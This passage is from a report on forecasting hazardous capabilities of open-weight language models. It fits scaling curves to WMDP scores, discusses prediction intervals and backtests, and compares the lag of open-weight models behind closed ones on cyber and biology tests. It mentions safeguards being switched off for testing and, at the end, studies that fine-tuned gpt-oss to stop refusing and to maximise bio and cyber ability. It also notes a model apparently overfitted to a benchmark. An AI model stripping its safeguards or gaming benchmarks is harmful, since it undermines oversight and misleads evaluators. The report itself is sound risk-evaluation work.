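- for logit mixing, a stronger model that solves the tasks and splits text into tokens in the same way

Simulated cyberattacks are probably the easiest place to start. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that testers could give a model a hint by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model continue from there. A tester could start models after step 8, 16 or 24 of a 32-step attack and fit one formula to all the results.

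The forecast could be too high for models trained on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were able to use a passage that contained an answer they had never learned. A hint therefore supplies such a model with knowledge that a larger model trained on the same filtered text might still lack.

### Fine-tuning and warning signs during training

Fine-tuning, or further training on a task, can also raise a small model's score above the floor. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it shifts the point of emergence to weaker models, and that more training examples shift it further. They fitted an "emergence law" to this shift and extrapolated it to models given only a few examples in the prompt. The method could predict emergence in models trained with up to 4 times as much compute as those used to fit the law.

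Fourfold growth in compute is a small increase to project across. Four times the compute of Llama-3.1 405B would train a dense model with about 1.6 trillion parameters on the same amount of text, while a dense model with ten trillion would need about 25 times as much. Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks also requires dangerous examples, so it has some of the same practical problems as hints. But for an open-weight model the fine-tuned score is useful even without a forecast, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it too.

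A developer might also get a warning during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to recognize a repeated sequence and continue it as before. Models usually first form a component that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random seed and recorded when this component appeared. Models that formed it earlier also learned induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the time induction took to appear. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

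Howe also forecast a range of steps within which induction would appear, and it appeared within that range in all 15 held-out runs. He then fixed the rule before training models with new settings, and it was right for 10 of 10 runs in one test and 9 of 10 in another.

False alarms depended heavily on the task. In one artificial language, the component was useful for something else, and the simple rule gave a false alarm on all ten models that could not learn induction. A rule that also required early signs of the behaviour itself gave no false alarms.

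The study covers one ability in two-layer models, and Howe writes that it doesn't establish that the method would work for the largest models. Nobody knows the corresponding early component for most dangerous abilities. A leading developer also usually has a single training run, with no comparison runs in which the ability can't develop. Even if the method worked at that scale, it would come too late to help decide what to leave out of the training text, although a developer could still pause the run.

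### Tests with a trend and tests without one

On WMDP's biology questions, even Llama-3.2 1B scores far above the guessing floor, and shortcuts probably explain only part of the gap. The curve therefore has a trend to fit rather than a long flat stretch at the floor, and hints would add little. The chemistry and cybersecurity scores start closer to the floor, but they also rise at every size. The remaining worry is that the slope may change at the largest sizes, for example if larger models start to learn many equally rare facts at about the same size.

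On long practical tasks, by contrast, models may fail every task until they are large. A small model's score of zero is then little help in predicting a larger model's score, because the small model may have failed at the first step or completed most of the steps without finishing.

The two kinds of test can also give opposite impressions of the same models. Suppose a task requires 32 independent pieces of knowledge, and a model has each one with a probability equal to its test score. At 85%, it would have all 32 about 0.6% of the time. At 95%, it would have them all 19% of the time, or 35 times as often. Real tasks aren't this strict, since people can look up missing facts and correct mistakes. But the number of completed tasks could still rise rapidly after knowledge scores have almost levelled off.

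## Fitting the curve and stating its uncertainty

A forecaster who expects hazard scores to keep rising smoothly still has to choose a formula, fit it to a few models and estimate how wrong the result could be. WMDP's biology questions can illustrate these steps. Dombrowski and colleagues give rounded accuracies of 55% for the 1B Llama and 85% for the 405B one, and two points are enough to work through the steps by hand. The result is not a serious forecast, because it uses only two of the five models and applies only to dense models trained much like the Llamas.

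### A projection from two points

The simplest curve is a straight line in the logarithm of size. Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count in billions, so that $x$ is 0 at 1B, 2.61 at 405B, 3 at one trillion and 4 at ten trillion. The score rises by 30 points over 2.61 factors of ten, or 11.5 points per factor:

$$\hat y = 55 + 11.5\,x$$

This gives 89.5% at one trillion parameters and 101% at ten trillion, which is impossible. A rising line always passes 100% eventually.

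The usual repair is a logistic curve, the same kind of S-curve that converts loss into accuracy, because it never crosses its limits:

$$\hat y(x) = F + \frac{C-F}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}}$$

$F$ is the floor, $C$ is the ceiling, and $a$ and $b$ set the curve's position and steepness. To fit the curve, the forecaster converts each score to $p$, its fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling, and takes the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns the curve into a straight line. With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the two scores have log-odds of 0.20 and 1.73, so the slope is 0.59 per factor of ten. The line reaches 1.97 at one trillion and 2.55 at ten trillion, which convert back to scores of 88% and 93%.

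The curve's floor should be at least 25% for a four-option test, because guessing scores 25%. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fix it at 25% for such tests. The effective floor can be higher. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored at least 50% from the answer options alone, so 50% is a reasonable upper extreme for the floor. The ceiling may be below 100% because some answer keys are wrong.

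| Curve | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 89.5% | 101% |
| Logistic, 0% to 100% | 88% | 93% |
| Logistic, 25% to 100% | 88% | 93% |
| Logistic, 50% to 100% | 89% | 96% |
| Logistic, 25% to 90% | 87% | 89% |

The curves nearly agree at one trillion parameters, partly because that is only 2.5 times the size of the largest model and partly because scores are already close to the test's maximum. Any rising curve that passes through 85% and can't exceed 100% must end up in the last 15 points. We therefore can't tell from this agreement whether dangerous ability has levelled off, just as we couldn't compare the mathematical ability of a mathematician and an accountant if both scored 98% on a school arithmetic test.

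At ten trillion, the choice of curve matters more. The projected share of wrong answers is 4% with the highest logistic curve and 11% with the lowest.

Five Llama scores are too few to show which curve is right. A logistic curve with an unknown floor and ceiling has four constants, so it will fit almost any five points that rise smoothly. It is better to set the floor and ceiling from other evidence, for example by having experts check the answer keys for the questions that the largest models miss. Van Adrichem and colleagues could compare several curves by how well they fit because they had a score for each model at every hint level.

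### The prediction interval

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a new model's score with a stated probability, usually 95%. For a straight-line fit, the standard formula is

$$\hat y \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of fitted models, $\bar x$ is their average position on the size axis, and $S_{xx}$ is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The residual spread $s$ measures how far the scores typically lie from the line. The multiplier $t$ is larger when there are fewer models, because fewer points give a rougher estimate of $s$. It is 3.18 for five models and 12.7 for three.

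Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter and $1/n$ for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the slope and grows with the square of the distance from the measured models. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows the same widening for forecasts of training loss and warns that the band is valid only if the assumed curve and floor are right.

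For the five Llama sizes, $\bar x$ is 1.17 and $S_{xx}$ is 4.44.

| Forecast for | Fitted models | $t$ | Square root | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | All five | 3.18 | 1.40 | 4.5 × $s$ |
| 10 trillion | All five | 3.18 | 1.73 | 5.5 × $s$ |
| 405 billion | 1B, 3B, 8B | 12.7 | 3.55 | 45 × $s$ |

The detailed biology scores of the five models (57%, 66%, 73%, 82% and 85%) give $s$ = 3.4 points. The forecast at one trillion is then 92%, plus or minus 15 points, a range of 77% to an impossible 107%.

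The scores also deviate from the line systematically. The 1B and 405B models fall about 3 points below it, while the three in between lie above it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends checking for such patterns before using a fit, because they can reveal a changing slope. Here, most of $s$ comes from fitting a straight line to a curved trend, but the formula treats that error as random noise.

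Fitting the line to log-odds instead, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, helps a good deal. It projects 89% accuracy at one trillion parameters (95% interval 81% to 94%) and 94% at ten trillion (87% to 97%). The forecast is less certain at ten trillion, and the interval is wider in log-odds, but it spans fewer percentage points because a large change in log-odds near the ceiling changes accuracy by only a few points.

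### A backtest on the Llama scores

A backtest fits a curve to only the smaller or older models and compares its forecast with known results. A straight line fitted to the three smallest Llamas accounts for 99.8% of the variation in their scores, with an $s$ of about 0.45 points, but it predicts 103% for the 405B model, which is 18 points too high. The interval extends 45 times $s$, or about 20 points, either way and just includes the true score. A nearly perfect fit to three models can therefore still give a useless forecast. The value of $s$ is rough because the published scores are rounded to whole points.

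The other curves do better:

| Curve | From 1B, 3B and 8B | From 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 103% | 93% |
| Logistic, 25% to 100% | 93% | 89% |
| Logistic, 25% to 90% | 87% | 86% |
| Actual score of the 405B model | 85% | 85% |

All six forecasts are too high, because gains in biology slowed more than any of these curves predict. The lower ceiling gives the best forecasts, but that is weak evidence that the ceiling is right, because a curve that starts from 73% at 8B and can't exceed 90% was bound to come fairly close.

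### Errors that the interval leaves out

The choice of questions adds a standard error of $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 1273}$, or about 1 percentage point, to a biology score of 85%. $s$ doesn't include this error, because every model answers the same questions and an unusually easy set would raise all the scores together. The error can be ignored when predicting the score on those questions, but not when using the score to estimate knowledge of hazardous biology in general.

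Models from one family also share their training text and methods, so they can all be better or worse than other developers' models of the same size. Cai and colleagues represent this by adding one shared term to the ability of every model in a family, on top of the effects of size and training tokens. Estimating how much that term varies between families requires scores from more than one family, and the five Llamas all belong to the same one. As a rough guide, Qwen-2.5 scores 1 or 2 points higher than Llama in biology and 6 or 7 points higher in cybersecurity at about 7 and 70 billion parameters. A forecast for another developer's model should therefore have a wider interval.

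The formula also assumes that the chosen curve and axis are correct. At ten trillion parameters, the logistic curves in the first table differ by 7 points. Replacing total parameters with active parameters changed the earlier forecast for a mixture-of-experts model by 5 points in biology and 11 in the other two subjects.

Changes in training method could matter most, and nobody can reliably quantify future ones. Past changes have been large. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the scores that the best 13-billion-parameter models reach. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, the estimate rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition mathematics (MATH Lvl 5) and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. The 15% figure is doubtful, since the same fit gives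 model size no effect on the early MMLU-Pro scores. Even so, a curve fitted to the early models would have been far too low for the later ones.

These errors shouldn't simply be added up, because they overlap. For example, part of the difference between Qwen and Llama comes from their training methods.

### How forecasts have fared elsewhere

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a backtest with far more models than the Llama series offers. It describes fitting curves to the accuracy of training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicting the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was below 3 percentage points for both a simple power law and a more flexible curve. The fit left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those scores were too noisy. However, the step from Llama-3.1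 405B to a dense ten-trillion-parameter model is much longer, at about 25 times the compute.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such forecasts work. They used Pythia, an open family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and included copies saved partway through training. The models wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, and the team predicted the success rate of the model trained with the most compute from the results of those trained with less. With one attempt per problem, forecasts were reliable only if the largest fitted model had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When the gap was larger, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

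A 25-fold step from the 405B Llama would be short enough by that rule, but the rule comes from a single model family with many checkpoints spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Even within range, the error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. For a model that solves 5% of the problems, an error of that size could put the forecast anywhere from 3.7% to 6.7%.

A neural network might forecast accuracy better than a chosen formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents one that learns from public models how accuracy tends to develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. But each forecast uses the accuracy measured so far and the model's losses on individual tokens, so a developer could use the network partway through a training run but not beforehand, when deciding what to leave out of the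 training text.

### Forecasting an upper boundary

All the projections so far estimate the median score, so about half of comparable models should score higher. The median is poorly suited to deciding whether to release an open-weight model, because people will keep training the model after release and the concern is what the strongest resulting versions can do. Underestimating a dangerous model is also usually a worse mistake than overestimating a harmless one.

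Zhang and colleagues estimate an upper boundary instead. They collected scores for thousands of models that had gone through post-training, and paired each score with the compute used to train the underlying base model. For each of six tests, they then fitted an S-curve meant to have 98% of the models at or below it. An ordinary fit penalises errors above and below the curve equally. Theirs uses the pinball loss:

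$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0.98\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y > \hat y\\ 0.02\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y \le \hat y\end{cases}$$

A model 10 points above the curve therefore counts 49 times as much as one 10 points below it, which pushes the curve up towards the highest-scoring models.

The best score at each level of compute depends on how many people tried, so fitting a curve to only the best scores would be simpler but less reliable. In the earliest period, the data contain 167 models based on Llama-3 8B and only 26 based on Llama-3 70B. The best of 167 will tend to score higher than the best of 26 even if the two base models are equally good. A single outlier can also determine the maximum. One modified version of Llama-3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks where the next-best version scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why, but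 overfitting to the benchmark or leaked test questions could explain it.

To test whether the boundary holds for later models, the researchers divided the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point shortfall means that 4% of models exceed the boundary, twice the intended share. Across all six tests, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute.

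Models exceeded the boundary more often than intended on MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. This problem was greatest when the curve was fitted to models from the earliest period. The team later tested about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries mostly held, again except in mathematics, where the newer models exceeded them mainly at high compute. Better training methods had raised the scores that a given amount of compute could achieve. The same may happen on hazard tests that depend on reasoning or practical skill, such as finding software flaws.

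Knowledge tests look more stable, at least when scores are plotted against compute. The large rise on MMLU-Pro at 13 billion parameters probably came partly from developers training small models on much more text, which raises their compute but not their size. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it in mathematics. If WMDP behaves like MMLU-Pro, its boundary would be only slightly above the scores of ordinary models.

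These checks tested whether each curve lasts over time. They don't show that a boundary can be extended to larger models, because Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered. A boundary for hazard scores might also be too low, because people who publish modified models usually want good results on popular benchmarks, and few of them are trying to improve a model's knowledge of pathogens. Somebody who did try might exceed it.

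### Ability scales for saturated tests

When most models score close to the maximum, a test is called saturated, and neither an average nor a boundary helps much. One remedy is to rate each question's difficulty and describe a model by the difficulty level at which it starts to fail.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents such scales for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. A rubric for each scale describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, and a language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The levels are roughly logarithmic. For a question at level 3, a group of about 1,000 people should have a better than 95% chance of including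 someone who can answer it.

The team measures an ability by plotting a model's success rate against the level of that ability the questions require. At each level, they use only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level, so that failing a question because of its hard logic doesn't count as a lack of scientific knowledge. They then fit an S-shaped curve, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Two models that score 95% and 97% on an easy test could have abilities of 3 and 5.

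The ratings come from the rubrics rather than from how many models fail a question, so adding new models doesn't shift the scale. New models can shift the scale in item response theory, the standard statistical theory of tests, because it estimates difficulty and ability together from all the models' answers.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to 15 models, including five Llamas with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In nearly all 18 abilities, the step from the second-largest to the largest Llama improved scores much less than earlier steps did. The same happened in a family of Qwen models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Plain accuracy on the whole set of questions also slowed, rising from 46.3% to 64.5% between the 11B and 90B Llamas (about 20 points per tenfold increase in size) and then to 68.3% at 405B (about 6 points per tenfold increase).

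This suggests that the flattening of the Llama biology curve is not just a ceiling effect. But the flattening doesn't show that larger models in general will stop improving. Meta trained the 405B model on about as much text as the smaller Llama-3.1 models, which may have limited its score. A larger model trained on more text might do better.

An ability scale also needs questions hard enough that even the best models fail them. Zhou and colleagues had few of these, and their strongest models still answered many level 5 questions correctly, so ability estimates above that level depend on extending the fitted curve. This problem would be worse for a hazard test, because testers would probably have to keep the hardest questions private.

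The difficulty ratings might reduce how often testers need to use such questions. Zhou and colleagues could predict fairly well from the ratings alone which questions a model would get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it missed, their method assigned the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For questions from benchmarks left out of the fit, the figure fell to 75%. This accuracy may be good enough for a rough estimate of the score on a private set of questions, but nobody should rely on it to clear a model for release.

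### What a reported projection should state

A single percentage for "a ten-trillion-parameter model" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A usable report would give:

- the test and version, and whether the score is raw or corrected for guessing
- the total and active parameters of the projected model, the amount of training text, and any filtering of that text
- the fitted models with their scores, and the measure of size
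- the formula, the reasons for its floor and ceiling, and the result from at least one other plausible curve
- whether the forecast is for a typical model or an upper boundary
- the prediction interval, its stated probability, and the errors it leaves out
- the result of a backtest over a similar distance

For the Llama example, such a report would project the raw WMDP biology accuracy of a typical dense model with ten trillion parameters, trained like the Llamas on about 15 trillion tokens of unfiltered text. A logistic curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, fitted to all five models, gives a forecast of 94%, with a 95% interval of 87% to 97%. With a ceiling of 90%, the forecast would stay below 90%. The interval doesn't account for changes in training method or differences between developers. In a backtest over a longer step, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the same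 kind of curve gave a prediction 8 points too high.

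## Projecting by date: the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones

Extending a size curve gives a forecaster a score for a one-trillion-parameter model but doesn't show when such a model will appear. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by some months, so a forecaster can instead take a closed model's test result and assume that an open-weight model will match it after the usual lag. This method doesn't require parameter counts, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

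### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, its researchers Edwards and Emberson used the index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time between the two dates.

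The measured lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. ECI scores are estimates, so the researchers recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months by that rule, and six months when they required the open-weight model's main score to be higher.

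Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows why the 5% rule matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (about 153.5, 18 November 2025). By those scores alone, K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and was at least six months behind by 28 May 2026. But the two models are less than 2 points apart, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than that, so K2.6 may well count as level with Gemini 3 Pro under the rule.

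Edwards and Emberson also found that on an average day the best open-weight model was 8 points below the leader, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The leading score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, so 8 points is six to seven months of progress. That is close to the stricter lag of six months, and the 5% rule explains most of the difference between this estimate and the four-month lag. The conversion is rough because the leading score rises in jumps. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

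An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, shows the same mismatch. The average lag is three months, but the gap is about 7 points, or nearly six months of progress at the recent rate. The three-month lag is better for projecting the earliest plausible date, and six months is better for a typical date.

Even six months may understate the lag. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers pay outside companies to run open-weight models, and some of those companies may run degraded versions.

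### Lags on cyber tests

A hazard forecast should use a lag measured on hazards if there is one. Cybersecurity has the best data, mostly from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) both report tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. For comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the same model's lag on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

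| Measure | Comparable closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, general index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

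A single model's lag can double depending on the test. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model that stalls partway through an attack may also have the hacking skill but be unable to keep a long plan going.

AISI summarises its findings as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the 32-step attack must be more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that came out seven months earlier and was not a leader in cyber ability even then.

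AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these figures. It also says the figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer figure. On a version of Epoch's index built from cyber tests, GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

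### Lags on biology tests

Comparisons of open-weight and closed models on biology also exist, but their results are less precise. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. Such refusals can make a closed model look less capable than it is. CAISI reduced this problem by testing closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

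RAND, an American research organisation, describes the biology capabilities of several open-weight models as "quite comparable" to those of the leading models, but doesn't estimate the lag in months. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions a lag of about four months, but its own test of 52 models measures refusals rather than knowledge. In that test, the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts, while the most cautious closed model refused almost all.

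Nearly saturated knowledge tests are a poor way to measure a lag. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview, each with an error of about 2 points. These scores suggest almost no lag, although Mythos Preview was far ahead on cyber tests. WMDP's biology questions probably have the same problem by now.

The older WMDP scores contain one usable comparison. Llama-3.1 70B, released in July 2024, did slightly better in all three subjects than GPT-4, released in March 2023. The lag was therefore at most 16 months, and it was shorter if another open-weight model matched GPT-4 earlier.

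### A forecast from Mythos Preview

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%.

The cyber lags above run from four months to somewhat more than seven, so a range of four to eight months seems fair. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same range for the general gap, based on external data. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so the forecast is that an open-weight model will first score 57% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench between August and December 2026. This range reflects only the spread of past lags, and there are too few of them to attach a probability to it.

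Two later models allow a partial check of the forecast. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, scored 32% in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, according to Tabbit's summary, *In a scoped cyber assessment it beat GLM-5.2, but ACE was 0/41* (2026). That is well short of 57%, as the forecast implies for July.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai measured its score at 54.4% and planned to publish the weights at the end of August. Z.ai's measurements seem to run a little high, since Z.ai scored GLM-5.2 at 24.4% and CAISI scored it at 21.4%. Scaling down by the same ratio puts GLM-5.3 at about 48%. So probably no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by the early end of the range, though one had passed GPT-5.5. The forecast fails if no open-weight model released by the end of December reaches 57%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, is an obvious model to test.

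GPT-5.5 scored 16 points lower than Mythos Preview but also came out in April, so the same calculation gives the same dates for matching it. The lag is an average over many closed models, and open-weight models will probably take longer than average to match a model that jumps well ahead of its rivals, as Mythos Preview did.

Ten runs of AISI's 32-step attack are too few to tell when an open-weight model matched a closed one. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, but it could still be as capable as the model that completed it in three.

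### Does the lag stay the same?

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, used data available in June 2026 to fit a line to the shrinking lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis's main index. The line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks, also from Artificial Analysis, had stayed flat at just under five months.

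On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models. This lag is between the two forecasts, slightly nearer the flat one. The check is only approximate because the paper used a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time.

Raschka also shows how much the lag varies between releases. He measured it on the day each model's weights became public:

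| Model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Ergo | 175 days |

After a release, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears or the new one is no longer the relevant comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on 4 November to 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch's average includes this waiting time, which is one reason to expect it to exceed a lag measured at release.

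Estimates of past lags also depend on the choice of test. Raschka puts Llama-3.1 405B 71 days behind, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that the model matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, more than a year after GPT-4's release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that using one set of benchmarks for every year is a mistake, because old tests no longer separate new models and old models all score near the floor on new tests.

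The lag could soon grow from 3–6 months to about nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's late-November article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article attributes this to tighter US controls on renting advanced chips to Chinese developers and new defences against distillation from closed models. A nine-month lag would move the late end of the Mythos Preview forecast to January 2027.

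### Is the lag the same for hazards?

Kimi K3 is evidence against this assumption. At release, it was 95 days behind closed models on Raschka's general index. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 95 days earlier, on 23 April, so the two models were about level on that index. But K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. CAISI calls the K3 assessment preliminary and bases its estimate of K3's cyber ability on this one benchmark.

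The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible because a developer can train on a closed model's answers to ordinary questions, but has fewer exploits to train on if the closed model refuses to write them.

Targeted training can have the opposite effect. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no lag on that test, but Barry's broader measure puts it six to seven months behind. Z.ai reported the CyberGym score itself, and the test covers only one part of an attack.

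The assumption would also fail if the leading open-weight developers filtered their training text as O'Brien and colleagues did. The biology lag could then grow much longer while the general lag stayed at four months.

### Will developers keep releasing weights?

Dombrowski and colleagues based their two hazard curves on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Both developers have since kept important models closed. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's servers, and Tom's Hardware reports the same of Alibaba's Qwen 4. Alibaba still has smaller open-weight models.

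Raschka's figures illustrate how much one such decision could change the lag. If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, Ergo would still have been available on 3 December, 177 days behind. The lag would then have been up to 177 days instead of 93, depending on what other open-weight models scored.

Axios reported on 14 August that Z.ai would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime. This delay hardly changes a forecast with a four-month range. OpenAI and Anthropic have set no end date for restricting access to their most capable cyber models. Organisations have to register to use those models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

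Open-weight models may lag further behind in future. In November, Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of open-weight releases. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. A developer that followed this advice might hold back the models with the highest hazard scores, which would increase the lag on dangerous abilities even if the lag in general ability stayed the same.

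### Comparing the two methods

The size method needs hazard scores from several comparable models, along with the planned model's size and training. The date method needs a closed model's result, an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and the same test run in the same way on both kinds of model. The last condition is easy to miss. For example, Z.ai and CAISI got different ExploitBench scores for the same model.

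Forecasts by date are easier to check than forecasts by size, because every closed model's published result becomes a test of the method within about a year. A size curve can pass a backtest on existing models, but nobody can check its value at ten trillion parameters until someone trains a model that large.

The date method has a much shorter range, however. Today's closed models indicate what open-weight models will be able to do over roughly the next four to eight months. To project to 2028, a forecaster would first have to predict what closed models will be able to do then, probably by extending a curve. The method also projects only the strongest open-weight model at a given date. Projecting the abilities of a 30-billion-parameter model on a home computer requires a different lag or a size curve.

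The two methods differ most clearly when progress comes from training rather than size. A size curve would not have predicted the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. But someone using the date method in June 2026 would have expected open-weight models to improve quickly over the following months, because closed models already had.

A size curve would instead give the higher projection if a developer suddenly released a far larger open-weight model. Suppose someone trained a dense ten-trillion-parameter model on unfiltered text and published its weights next month. The date method would put it some months behind the closed leaders, because open-weight models have always lagged them. A size curve would put it well above any existing open-weight model, and would be the better guide on a test of rare facts, where total parameters seem to matter most.

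## From a projected score to a projected risk

Whether a forecaster projects by size or by date, the result is a test score. For a higher score to mean more danger, someone has to get the knowledge out of the model and achieve something with it, such as completing a laboratory procedure, and that achievement has to make an attack more likely or more harmful. Much of a gain in the score could be lost at these steps, but the gain could also grow, because real users can add tools that the test did not allow.

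### What further training got out of gpt-oss

A test of a model as released can understate what a skilled user could get from it, because the user can train it further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to measure this higher capability for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published its weights in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They then made two versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and the other in cybersecurity.

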